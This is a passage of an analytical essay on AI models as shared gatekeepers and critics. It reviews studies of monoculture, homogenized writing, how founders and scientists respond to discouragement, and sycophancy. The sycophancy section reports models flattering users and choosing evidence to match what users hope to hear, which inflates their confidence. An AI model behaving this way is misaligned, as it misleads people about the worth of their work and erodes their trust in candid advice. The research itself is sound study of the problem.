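The risk is 37% with 1,000 novels, and all the models trained on that set may then reject the unusual kind, however many models there are. Reducing the risk to 1% takes about 4,600 novels, and 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

People who consult the same model can get different verdicts, because their prompts and past conversations differ and the experiments on wording showed that such differences matter. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) sets out conditions under which personalised models preserve variety in how people write, and something similar might be true of verdicts. But variety helps a good novel only if it gives the novel a new chance to succeed. Sunkavalli's essay scores were fairly repeatable from one run to the next, so most of a model's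 assessment of a text stayed the same. If a friendly chat history led to kinder verdicts, it would also help bad novels as much as good ones. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wu and others in which changing the prompts and settings did not restore variety to a model's output.

Another remedy is to average the scores of many judges. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that all used this average hired slightly better candidates than firms that each used a different judge, and both groups did better than firms that all used the same judge. But the simulated judges made independent errors. In the Kickstarter tournament, averaging rarely helped, probably because the models' errors were too similar.

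### Are human gatekeepers more independent?

Human gatekeepers share tastes too. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so different managers' judgments are not independent. Kleinberg and Raghavan accept that their argument applies to any group of judges, human or not, who agree too closely.

The evidence suggests people still vary more than models. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models and people played games that sometimes rewarded them for matching others' choices. When they had no reason to agree or disagree, the models' choices were much more alike than the people's. In Csaszar and colleagues' startup competition, individual investors' ratings correlated at only 0.25. In the résumé test, the errors of typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, though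 that figure is partly inflated because any mistake in the human ratings counted as an error for every model. Taken at face value, these correlations would give a good novel about an 84% chance with five people and between 64% and 75% with five different assistants.

Disagreement between human judges, like that between the NeurIPS committees, gives rejected authors a reason to try again, though it can also look like incompetence. Many papers rejected by NeurIPS later appeared elsewhere.

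Many novelists and founders had no critic before, or only their friends, so an assistant isn't necessarily replacing a range of expert opinions. This is a good argument for using an assistant to find faults in a draft or plan. Suppose its corrections cut each editor's chance of wrongly rejecting a good novel from 60% to 50%. The novel's chance of finding a publisher would rise from 92% to 97%. But a novelist without a critic also had nobody telling her to stop. If the assistant gave the same corrections but also wrongly persuaded 60% of novelists with good novels to give up, only 39% of good novels would be published.

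### When nobody tries the alternative

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that most objections to monoculture fail or are indecisive. The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture may leave people with too little experience of unfamiliar options. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking whichever had done better so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people stopped choosing it and nobody discovered the mistake. When people were split into groups that could see only their own group's results, it was more likely that at least one group would keep trying the better option, so the combined results showed more often which option was better.

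A shared critic could do the same to a new kind of novel. If the first three fail and the critic learns from this, it may discourage everyone writing a fourth. The shelved novels produce no sales figures, so later models would have no data showing that the advice was wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the harm, because a publisher that judges for itself can pick up good novels that its rivals overlook. They cite a proof that when firms can choose their own methods, the total value of their choices is at least half the best possible. That is a weak guarantee, though they say the loss is usually much smaller than half. Competition between publishers can't help a novel that its author never submits.

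### What gatekeepers do with models now

The clearest documented cases of publishers screening books with AI involve detecting AI authorship, not judging quality. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes a British publisher, reportedly part of Penguin Random House, that ran a debut novel through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The author's agent dropped her, even though she had provided 11 drafts and her planning notes. According to a Substack note by Schmidt, two other detectors had not flagged the book, which had already sold in several countries. One program's result therefore affected the book's prospects with every publisher, much as a shared judge of quality would.

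*AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Penguin Random House openly says it uses AI detection, while Simon & Schuster rejects conclusions based on detectors because the tools produce false positives. When asked whether agents run submissions through the detector Pangram, the literary agent McKean (2026) replied, "We have so many better things to do" (*Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*).

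There is much less evidence that publishers use models to judge quality. Entangled Text's *Big Five publishers use AI tools quietly while fighting* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI writing software, summarises a *Wired* report on HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette. According to the post, staff use models for marketing copy and emails to agents, and some agents suspect that editors have used AI to write rejection letters. Even if they have, the editors may have judged the books themselves. A contract clause quoted in *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* lets the publisher Knopf use AI tools on an author's book for purposes that include, but are not limited to, indexing, search terms and book club questions.

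Publishers have also said little. Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI*, asked more than 30 editors how they handled AI-written submissions, and none would tell her. When Publishers Weekly (2026) asked the five largest American publishers about AI, only Penguin Random House replied. It is therefore unclear whether any of the publishers that didn't answer uses a model to sort manuscripts.

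Academic publishing has better records. About a year after ChatGPT's launch, The Chronicle contacted 15 major publishers. The five that replied, which together publish about 7,700 journals, said AI tools never made decisions alone. Individual reviewers are harder to monitor, and some already use AI, as some did at ICLR. If several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, the editor may mistake one opinion for several independent ones.

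Venture capital firms were involved in DIALECTIC and VCBench, but tests on past startups don't show how often an investor turns down a founder because of a model's verdict.

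## Whether revising on a model's advice makes work more alike

If an assistant tells a hundred novelists that their openings are slow, and most respond by adding a murder to page one, each opening may improve while the books become more alike. Researchers call this loss of variety across a group of works homogenization. Experiments have found it when models supply ideas or text, but there is much less evidence that it happens when models only criticise.

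### How advice could make drafts converge

Suppose one novel has a pace of 2 and another a pace of 8, on a scale from 0 (slow) to 10 (fast), and both authors revise on the advice of a model that steers books towards 6. If each round of revision moves a book 30% of the way to 6, the paces become 3.2 and 7.4 after one round, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 4.2. After three rounds it is about 2.

With many authors, let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the drafts, τ the spread of the critics' preferences and λ the fraction of the way each author moves. If authors and critics are matched at random, the spread after one round is

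$$\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2 + \lambda^2\tau^2}$$

When everyone uses the same critic, τ is zero. The table shows how much of the original spread remains if authors move 30% of the way toward their critic's preference with each revision. In the cases with several critics, the critics' preferences vary as much as the original drafts did.

| Rounds of revision | One critic for everybody | A different critic for each author | A new critic for each author every round |
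|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 34% | 74% | 52% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% | 42% |

Drafts become more alike at first even when each author has a different critic, because most advice makes an unusual draft more typical. Over time, the work of authors who keep their own critics becomes about as varied as those critics' tastes, while the work of authors who share a critic converges on that critic's taste.

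Sharing a critic makes authors' work more alike only if the critic's taste is stable, the authors follow its advice, and the advice reflects that taste. Sunkavalli's repeatable essay scores suggest that a model's taste is fairly stable. But some advice only corrects mistakes, and fixing a continuity error, such as a dead character answering the phone, doesn't make a novel more like other novels. A critic could even increase variety by telling each author to expand whatever is most unusual in her draft.

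### Measuring how alike two works are

Most of the experiments measure similarity with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model produces from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small example needs only three numbers, for how much a sentence concerns time, water and crime. Suppose one metaphor comparing time to a river scores (3, 2, 0), another river metaphor scores (3, 1, 0), and a metaphor comparing time to a thief scores (3, 0, 2). The cosine similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is

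$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

The two river metaphors have a similarity of 0.96. The first river metaphor and the thief metaphor share only their subject, but their similarity is still 9/13, or 0.69. The three pairs average 0.82. A common measure of diversity is 1 minus that average, which is 0.18 here.

A high similarity score may therefore just reflect that everyone answered the same question. The measure can also miss real convergence, since rewording a story may change its embedding without changing the plot.

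### How similar models' own answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

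Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a proper baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same request score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

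The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. They point out that people have used it since Heraclitus, so the models might be reproducing a human habit. Settling this would require human answers to the same requests, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect.

Other research suggests that people vary more than models. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that found models' responses to creative tasks much more alike than people's. In a short-story experiment described below, the average similarity was 0.81 for a model and 0.47 for people given the same writing prompts.

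Jiang and colleagues also compared model judges with 25 human ratings of each answer. The judges' scores matched the average human rating less well for answers on which people disagreed. An author who revises to raise a model's score may therefore be getting poor guidance on matters of taste. But if people's disagreements cancel out, the average ratings of those answers will be close together, which would lower any judge's correlation with the averages.

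### When the model supplies ideas or text

In the best-known early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave writers story ideas from a model. Raters found the individual stories more creative, but the ideas made different writers' stories more similar. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays by people working alone with essays written using a basic language model or InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. In both experiments the model contributed content, so neither tests the effect of criticism.

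How alike the work becomes also depends on how people use the model's text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), complete drafts by a model were very similar, and many of the short stories began with some version of "I woke up". People rarely submitted these drafts unchanged. Their edits and further requests restored much of the variety, though on most measures the results were still more alike than work by people alone. People rewarded for originality copied less of the model's text and produced more varied work. People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions, and their work was more alike.

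*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared several kinds of help in an experiment where 486 people were asked to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. Three other groups wrote an initial idea and then received one of the kinds of help in the table. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the final ideas. The quality figures are differences from the group without a model, in standard deviations.

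| What the model did | Quality | Change in diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | +0.55 | −0.09 |
| Suggested alternatives and ways to develop the idea | +0.13 (could be chance) | −0.03 |
| Offered facts and analogies, then asked questions | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The last column measures how far ideas moved from the average initial idea. If everyone had moved in the same new direction, this score would have risen even though the ideas were no more varied. Comparing the final ideas with each other avoids that problem. Ideas developed through questions were 0.76 standard deviations more varied than rewritten ones, and about as varied as those from people who chatted freely.

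Effort may explain part of the difference. In a sample of 20 conversations from each group, 90% of the people whose ideas the model rewrote accepted the result without developing it, while most of those who answered questions developed their ideas substantially. Maier and colleagues report that the findings held in a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, a task closer to a founder's. But the question group also received facts and analogies.

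### When the model reviews the work

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the work on short stories into planning, writing, reviewing and revising. The contributors were 333 people and GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old. Each did one step and passed the result to the next, and every story went through two rounds of review and revision. The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt.

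| Steps done by people | Steps done by the model | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.53 |
| Revising | Planning, writing, reviewing | 0.40 |
| Planning | Writing, reviewing, revising | 0.36 |
| Writing | Planning, reviewing, revising | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | Planning, writing, revising | 0.21 |
| None | All | 0.19 |

Other people rated the model's stories as more creative than the all-human ones, by 5.10 to 4.35 on a seven-point scale.

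When people wrote the drafts, two rounds of review and revision by the model reduced the stories' diversity by 0.08. This doesn't isolate the effect of the model's criticism, because the model also changed the text. When a model wrote the drafts and people decided what to change after reading the model's criticism, diversity rose by 0.23. The criticism did not stop people from making the stories more varied, but the drafts were so alike that there was little variety to lose.

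Diversity also fell by 0.11 over two rounds of revision in the all-human group. Some of this drop probably came from drafts returning to the assigned subject. For example, one writer ignored a prompt about an AI gaining consciousness and described a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person turned the scene into an AI's first experience of having a body. Researchers studying a model's criticism therefore need to compare it with human criticism, or they could blame the model for convergence that any revision would cause.

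*Large Language Model in Creative Work* comes closer to isolating the effect of a model's criticism. Experts and nonexperts wrote advertisements either without a model, with a model as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the writing, or with a model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on their own text. The researchers measured quality by the clicks each ad received on social media. Feedback improved the nonexperts' ads. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse.

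Feedback also brought the nonexperts' ads closer in meaning to the experts' ads. This is the best sign here that a model's criticism can pull people's work towards a common standard. But ads can move closer to the experts' ads and still differ from each other as much as the experts' ads do. A chatbot's feedback can also include suggested wording, so it may supply text as well as criticism.

### Blind criticism among model writers

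In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a form of criticism to reduce convergence. Three copies of a model, each with a different persona such as "Humanistic Writer", wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words. They criticised each other's drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. The researchers compared this method with a model working alone and with three other group methods: a debate, an open discussion, and a teacher who gave feedback to every writer.

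The table gives the results for a small Llama model. Novelty is 1 minus a story's similarity to the closest passage in a collection of 1,003 classic science fiction novels.

| Method | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.345 |
| Teacher | 0.393 |
| Debate | 0.424 |
| Discussion | 0.435 |
| Blind review | 0.441 |

The teacher method, which most resembles many authors consulting one assistant, produced the least novelty of the four group methods. The researchers suggest that central feedback can steer writers towards similar revisions. The novelty measure can't confirm this because it compares stories with classic novels, so three identical stories could all score high. Blind review scored only slightly higher than open discussion, in which writers kept reading each other's drafts, so it is uncertain whether hiding revisions helps.

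These results are only weak evidence about people. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tendencies, and a persona changes only part of that. Human authors differ much more to begin with, so they have more variety to lose, but they can also reject advice that doesn't suit their book. A writing group could easily try the same design by having members exchange comments on first drafts, then revise without seeing each other's new versions.

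### Testing criticism on its own

None of these experiments clearly isolates the effect of a model's criticism on variety among human authors or founders. A suitable test would have people write their own drafts and then assign them at random to one of four groups:

- **No feedback.** They get the same extra time to revise.
- **Human criticism.** Each author gets a different human critic.
- **Model criticism.** One model identifies problems but offers no ideas or wording.
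- **Model rewriting.** The same model also revises the text.

The researchers would then compare how much variety each group lost between the first draft and the last. If the model-criticism group lost more than the human-criticism group, a shared critic would be the likely cause. If only the rewriting group lost more, the cause would be the model's text.

The distinction can never be perfect, since criticism usually implies a remedy. If a model calls an ending too bleak, it has in effect suggested a happier one, and every author who hears this may revise in the same direction. The researchers would also need to record which comments each author followed, because a model's advice could appear not to make work more alike only because everyone ignored it.

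### Who loses when works become more alike

Suppose a reader is choosing among ten novels that she would rate 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If she finds her favourite, she can expect to rate it about 7.5, assuming a normal distribution. Now suppose all ten authors revise on the same model's advice, which raises the average to 6.3 but makes the books so alike that the standard deviation falls to 0.5. She can then expect to rate her favourite about 7.1.

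The books are better on average, but the reader is worse off because she has lost the one that suited her unusually well. A reader who picks at random gains 0.3 points, so the loss falls on people who choose carefully or get good recommendations. A single author has little reason to consider this loss, since her own revision improves her book and hardly affects the variety on offer.

Authors can lose too if they all end up competing for the same readers. Kim and colleagues describe work by Raghavan (2024) on a game that rewards players for being both accurate and different from their rivals. A player may do better using a model no one else uses than using the most accurate one. Likewise, the assistant's advice to the meal-kit founder to offer more vegetarian dishes may be sound for one company but much less useful once her competitors have followed it.

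## What people do after being encouraged or told to stop

A verdict can only help or harm people who act on it, and many inventors carried on after the Canadian service advised them to give up. In a survey reported in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007), 29% of the inventors given this advice kept spending money on their inventions and 51% kept spending time on them.

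### Why inventors carried on

After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it, and someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. This could be the sunk-cost bias, in which people continue because of what they have already paid. It could also be that some inventions cost more to develop than others, so their inventors spend more both before and after a review.

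Inventors' overconfidence in their own judgment did not affect whether they persisted. Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also found this, but reports that an illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events) contributed to their persistence. The more time inventors had spent on an idea, the more likely they were to discount the advice to stop.

The service's experts advised against 411 of the ideas from 1989–1993, and 15 of those sold. If 51% of the 411 inventors kept working, and only they could have made a sale, roughly 7% of those who continued made one. *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003) found that inventions from the service that reached the market stayed there for about ten years on average, but most lost money, according to Åstebro's separate study of their returns. Both findings include inventions that the experts had encouraged.

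The estimate also casts some doubt on the experts' record. Only 3.6% of the ideas they rejected sold, but about half of those inventors may have stopped work. If the dropped ideas would have sold as often as the ones inventors kept working on, the true chance of success for a rejected idea was about 7%, which would halve the break-even value of success. The dropped ideas were probably weaker, and Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that the advice had little effect on outcomes. Still, anyone who checks a chatbot's verdicts against its users' later results will face the same problem, because some users may drop ideas that would have succeeded.

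### Founders who learned their rank

Some people in the inventor survey would have stopped anyway, so it can't show how many stopped because of the advice. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) compared American new-venture competitions where founders were privately told how judges had ranked them with competitions where judges ranked founders but didn't tell them. Learning of a low rank increased abandonment by 13%.

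An earlier draft by Howell covers 4,328 ventures in 87 competitions. In 34 competitions, founders received an email giving their rank, and in the other 53 they learned only whether they had won. Howell counted a venture as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016, so a founder still working alone counted as having quit. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the losers' chances of survival and those of higher-ranked losers who did not learn their rank.

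| | Did not learn their rank | Learned their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the losers | 0 | +7 |
| Lower half of the losers | −6 | −8 |
| Gap | 6 | 15 |

Lower-ranked ventures failed more often even when their founders did not know the rank, so the judges had some skill. When founders knew their rank, the gap in failure rates between lower- and higher-ranked ventures was 8.6 percentage points wider, an increase equal to 13% of the average failure rate of about 66%.

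The 13% figure overstates discouragement because part of the difference came from encouragement. Howell concludes that good ranks persuaded near-winners to continue at least as much as bad ranks persuaded the weakest founders to quit. The table is consistent with this, although ventures in the competitions that gave feedback were also more mature, which would have raised survival in the right-hand column.

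One competition, the Cleantech Open, told founders their ranks only in 2011. A low rank reduced survival by 11 to 13 percentage points more that year than in the surrounding years, so differences between competitions are less likely to explain the main result. Most of the effect appeared within six months.

Howell found little sign that the feedback had prevented any big successes. Other companies later bought 2.1% of the low-ranked ventures whose founders knew their rank and 3.2% of those whose founders did not. All of these deals seem to have been small, and no low-ranked venture went public. But very large successes are too rare for this to be conclusive. The worked example had one $50 million company among 755 rejected founders. At that rate, there would be about a 12% chance of finding no such company among 1,603 ventures, the number of low-ranked ventures whose founders did not know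 their rank. Howell also checked on some of the ventures only a year or two after their competition.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists whose applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 scored just below the funding line with 561 whose applications scored just above it. The two groups had been alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier publications and citations, so narrowly missing funding was almost no indication of a scientist's ability.

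A year later, the group that narrowly missed NIH funding had 11.2% fewer active applicants than the group that won it. The researchers estimate that a near miss added a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. Discouragement may not be the only reason. The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years, and some of the others may have left because they ran out of money.

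Scientists who stayed after a near miss did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. One possible reason is selection. If less able or less determined scientists left after a near miss but stayed after a win, the remaining near-miss group would look better even if nobody had improved.

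To test this, the researchers removed scientists from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share. They removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, which raised the success rate of those who remained. Before this adjustment, the near-miss group's odds of producing a highly cited paper were 25% higher in the first five years and 19% higher in the next five. After the adjustment, the odds were still 17% higher. Since the adjustment assumes something close to the worst case, selection probably explains only a small part of the gap.

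The gap is less certain than it first appears. Some of the strongest statistical results come from counting each paper as separate evidence, although each scientist wrote many. Another analysis, based on which side of the funding line each score fell, found an advantage that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The researchers found that changes in collaborators, institutions and research topics did not explain the improvement, and they suggest that effort or determination may have played a part.

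Even if the improvement is real, it did not help those who left. Suppose 89 near-miss scientists stayed for every 100 winners. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person, so a 21% higher success rate would give the near-miss group about 8% more highly cited papers in total than the winners. On these figures, science lost nothing overall, but about one near-miss scientist in nine left after a decision that was close to random.

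The result may not apply to a novelist whose manuscript a model rates as hopeless. Both groups of scientists wrote highly cited papers at more than twice the normal rate, and the researchers say they cannot tell how far their findings extend beyond near misses.

### Business advice from a model

The evidence so far concerns human verdicts. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested advice from a model in an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a random selection of them access to a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. (A later summary by the HBS AI Institute says the team followed over 300, so the final results may come from a smaller sample.)

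The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they chose to follow, since the two groups did not seem to ask different questions or get different advice.

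The assistant advised people on how to run their existing businesses, so the experiment did not test whether they would close if told to. It does suggest that a correct diagnosis may not help much if the person can't tell it from the poor suggestions around it. The meal-kit founder has no sales yet, so she can't know which of the two groups she resembles.

### What flattery does to confidence and trust

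*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people trusted a sycophantic model more than a less flattering one. They rated it more capable and more moral, and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic model as from close friends and family. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

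These experiments were mostly about personal matters. If founders respond the same way, flattery could do harm beyond the first false encouragement, because founders who trust the model more may stop asking people who would have pointed out the problem.

A model can also mislead someone without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Some saw examples that a model had chosen to fit their current guess, and others saw random examples that fitted the true rule. The first group became more confident but were less likely to find the rule. Confidence also rose by an average of 5.4 points among people who used an ordinary GPT model with no instruction to flatter.

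The researchers explain this with Bayes' theorem, which can be applied to the founder too. Suppose she thinks her plan has a 9% chance and asks a model what it knows about the market. If favourable facts are twice as likely to turn up for good plans as for bad ones, three of them multiply her odds by eight:

$$\frac{0.09}{0.91} \times 2^3 \approx 0.79$$

This is a probability of 44%. But if the model would have found three favourable facts for any plan, they give her no new evidence and her chance is still 9%. Her only mistake is to assume that the model picked the facts without regard to what she hoped to hear.

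### Candid against flattering feedback on people's own work

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to candid or flattering model feedback on a real project, such as a company or a novel, and then recorded who gave up. In the closest study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote their own drafts, got feedback at least twice from GPT-5.4-mini, and then revised. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the model: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or ordinary.

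The objective version led people to expand their emails more than the mildly sycophantic one did. A newer model scored the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between the four groups. But with only about 50 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation. In a second study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. Those who talked to the objective version were more likely than those who used the ordinary model to become less confident in their opinions, but no more likely to change them.

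People also rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

In an experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), participants wrote a short piece and received criticism written by GPT-4, along with a high or low overall rating that the researchers had assigned at random. They did not know where the feedback came from. The treatments changed how much people revised, but not how good the result was. If this holds for longer work, a novelist could benefit from a model's criticism without seeing its overall rating.

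Writing an email for a researcher is very different from working on a novel for three years, and nobody in these experiments had a reason to quit. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered in 2026, varies how often a model agrees with people's wrong answers to quiz questions. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that a research group at MIT has begun studying how different levels of sycophancy affect users. A trial with real founders would need about 450 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect on quitting as large as the one in Howell's competitions. Finding out whether the right people quit would take far more people.

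### Who listens, and how that changes the harm

If all founders were equally likely to obey a negative verdict, disobedience would reduce its benefits and its harms by the same proportion. The balance changes when founders who would succeed obey more or less often than those who would fail. In the worked example, the judge rejected 755 founders, of whom 27 would have succeeded. Let $h_s$ be the share of those 27 who obey and $h_f$ the share of the other 728. With *C* the remaining cost and *V* the value of success, the group's net gain from the advice is

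$$728\,h_f\,C - 27\,h_s\,(V - C)$$

The table uses a cost of $20,000 and a value of $500,000, at which the advice slightly benefits the group if everyone obeys.

| Would-be successes who obey | Would-be failures who obey | Net gain for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1.6 million |
| 50% | 50% | $0.8 million |
| 25% | 50% | $4.0 million |
| 75% | 50% | −$2.4 million |

The same verdicts can therefore help or harm, depending on who follows them. At these values, the advice does more harm than good if people who would succeed are more than about 12% more likely to follow it than those who would fail.

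Some of Howell's results suggest that founders ignore advice for sensible reasons. Those who had already raised outside money, and so had independent evidence that someone believed in the venture, responded less to a low rank. Founders responded to low marks for their finances, business model, market and team, but not for their technology, which they probably understood better than the judges. They also responded much less when there were fewer judges or the judges disagreed, although founders never saw individual scores. Gius (2024) reports in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* that, across 67 competitions, startups were more likely to succeed when judges disagreed about them. Founders may therefore have discounted the low ranks that most deserved to be discounted. A chatbot gives one opinion, so its user can't tell whether a panel would have disagreed.

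Other differences in how people respond seem to have less to do with the venture. A low rank reduced survival by 18 percentage points among women and 7 among men, though the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, and women's ventures are as good as men's, a mistaken low rank is more likely to stop a good company if a woman runs it. Optimism and past spending also made the Canadian inventors persist, and neither is good evidence that an idea will sell.

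*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) studied reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, who received a model's comments on their reviews. Less experienced reviewers were more likely to change their reviews, while experienced ones tended to stand by what they had written. By analogy, a first-time novelist may be more likely to act on a model's verdict than someone with five published books, and she has no sales record to weigh against it.

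People can also choose their critic. An optimistic founder who dislikes a candid answer can rephrase the question or switch to a friendlier assistant, and the ratings in Naveed and Fain's study suggest that many would be tempted to. A novelist who doubts her work may ask for brutal honesty, and if that makes the model reject more manuscripts, its rejection is weaker evidence that hers is bad. If people make these choices, discouragement will mostly reach those who were already close to quitting, whether or not their work is good, and will seldom reach the overconfident.

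The total harm also depends on how many people ask. If 8.6% of rejected founders quit because of the verdict, about 65 of the 755 would quit, including two or three who would have succeeded. If an assistant rejected a million founders' plans with the same accuracy and effect, about 3,100 founders who would have succeeded would quit. A chatbot could influence founders less than the judges in Howell's competitions did, because an average of 17 judges scored each venture and founders paid less attention to smaller panels. It could also influence them more, because people can consult a chatbot before they tell anyone else about the idea, when giving up is easiest.
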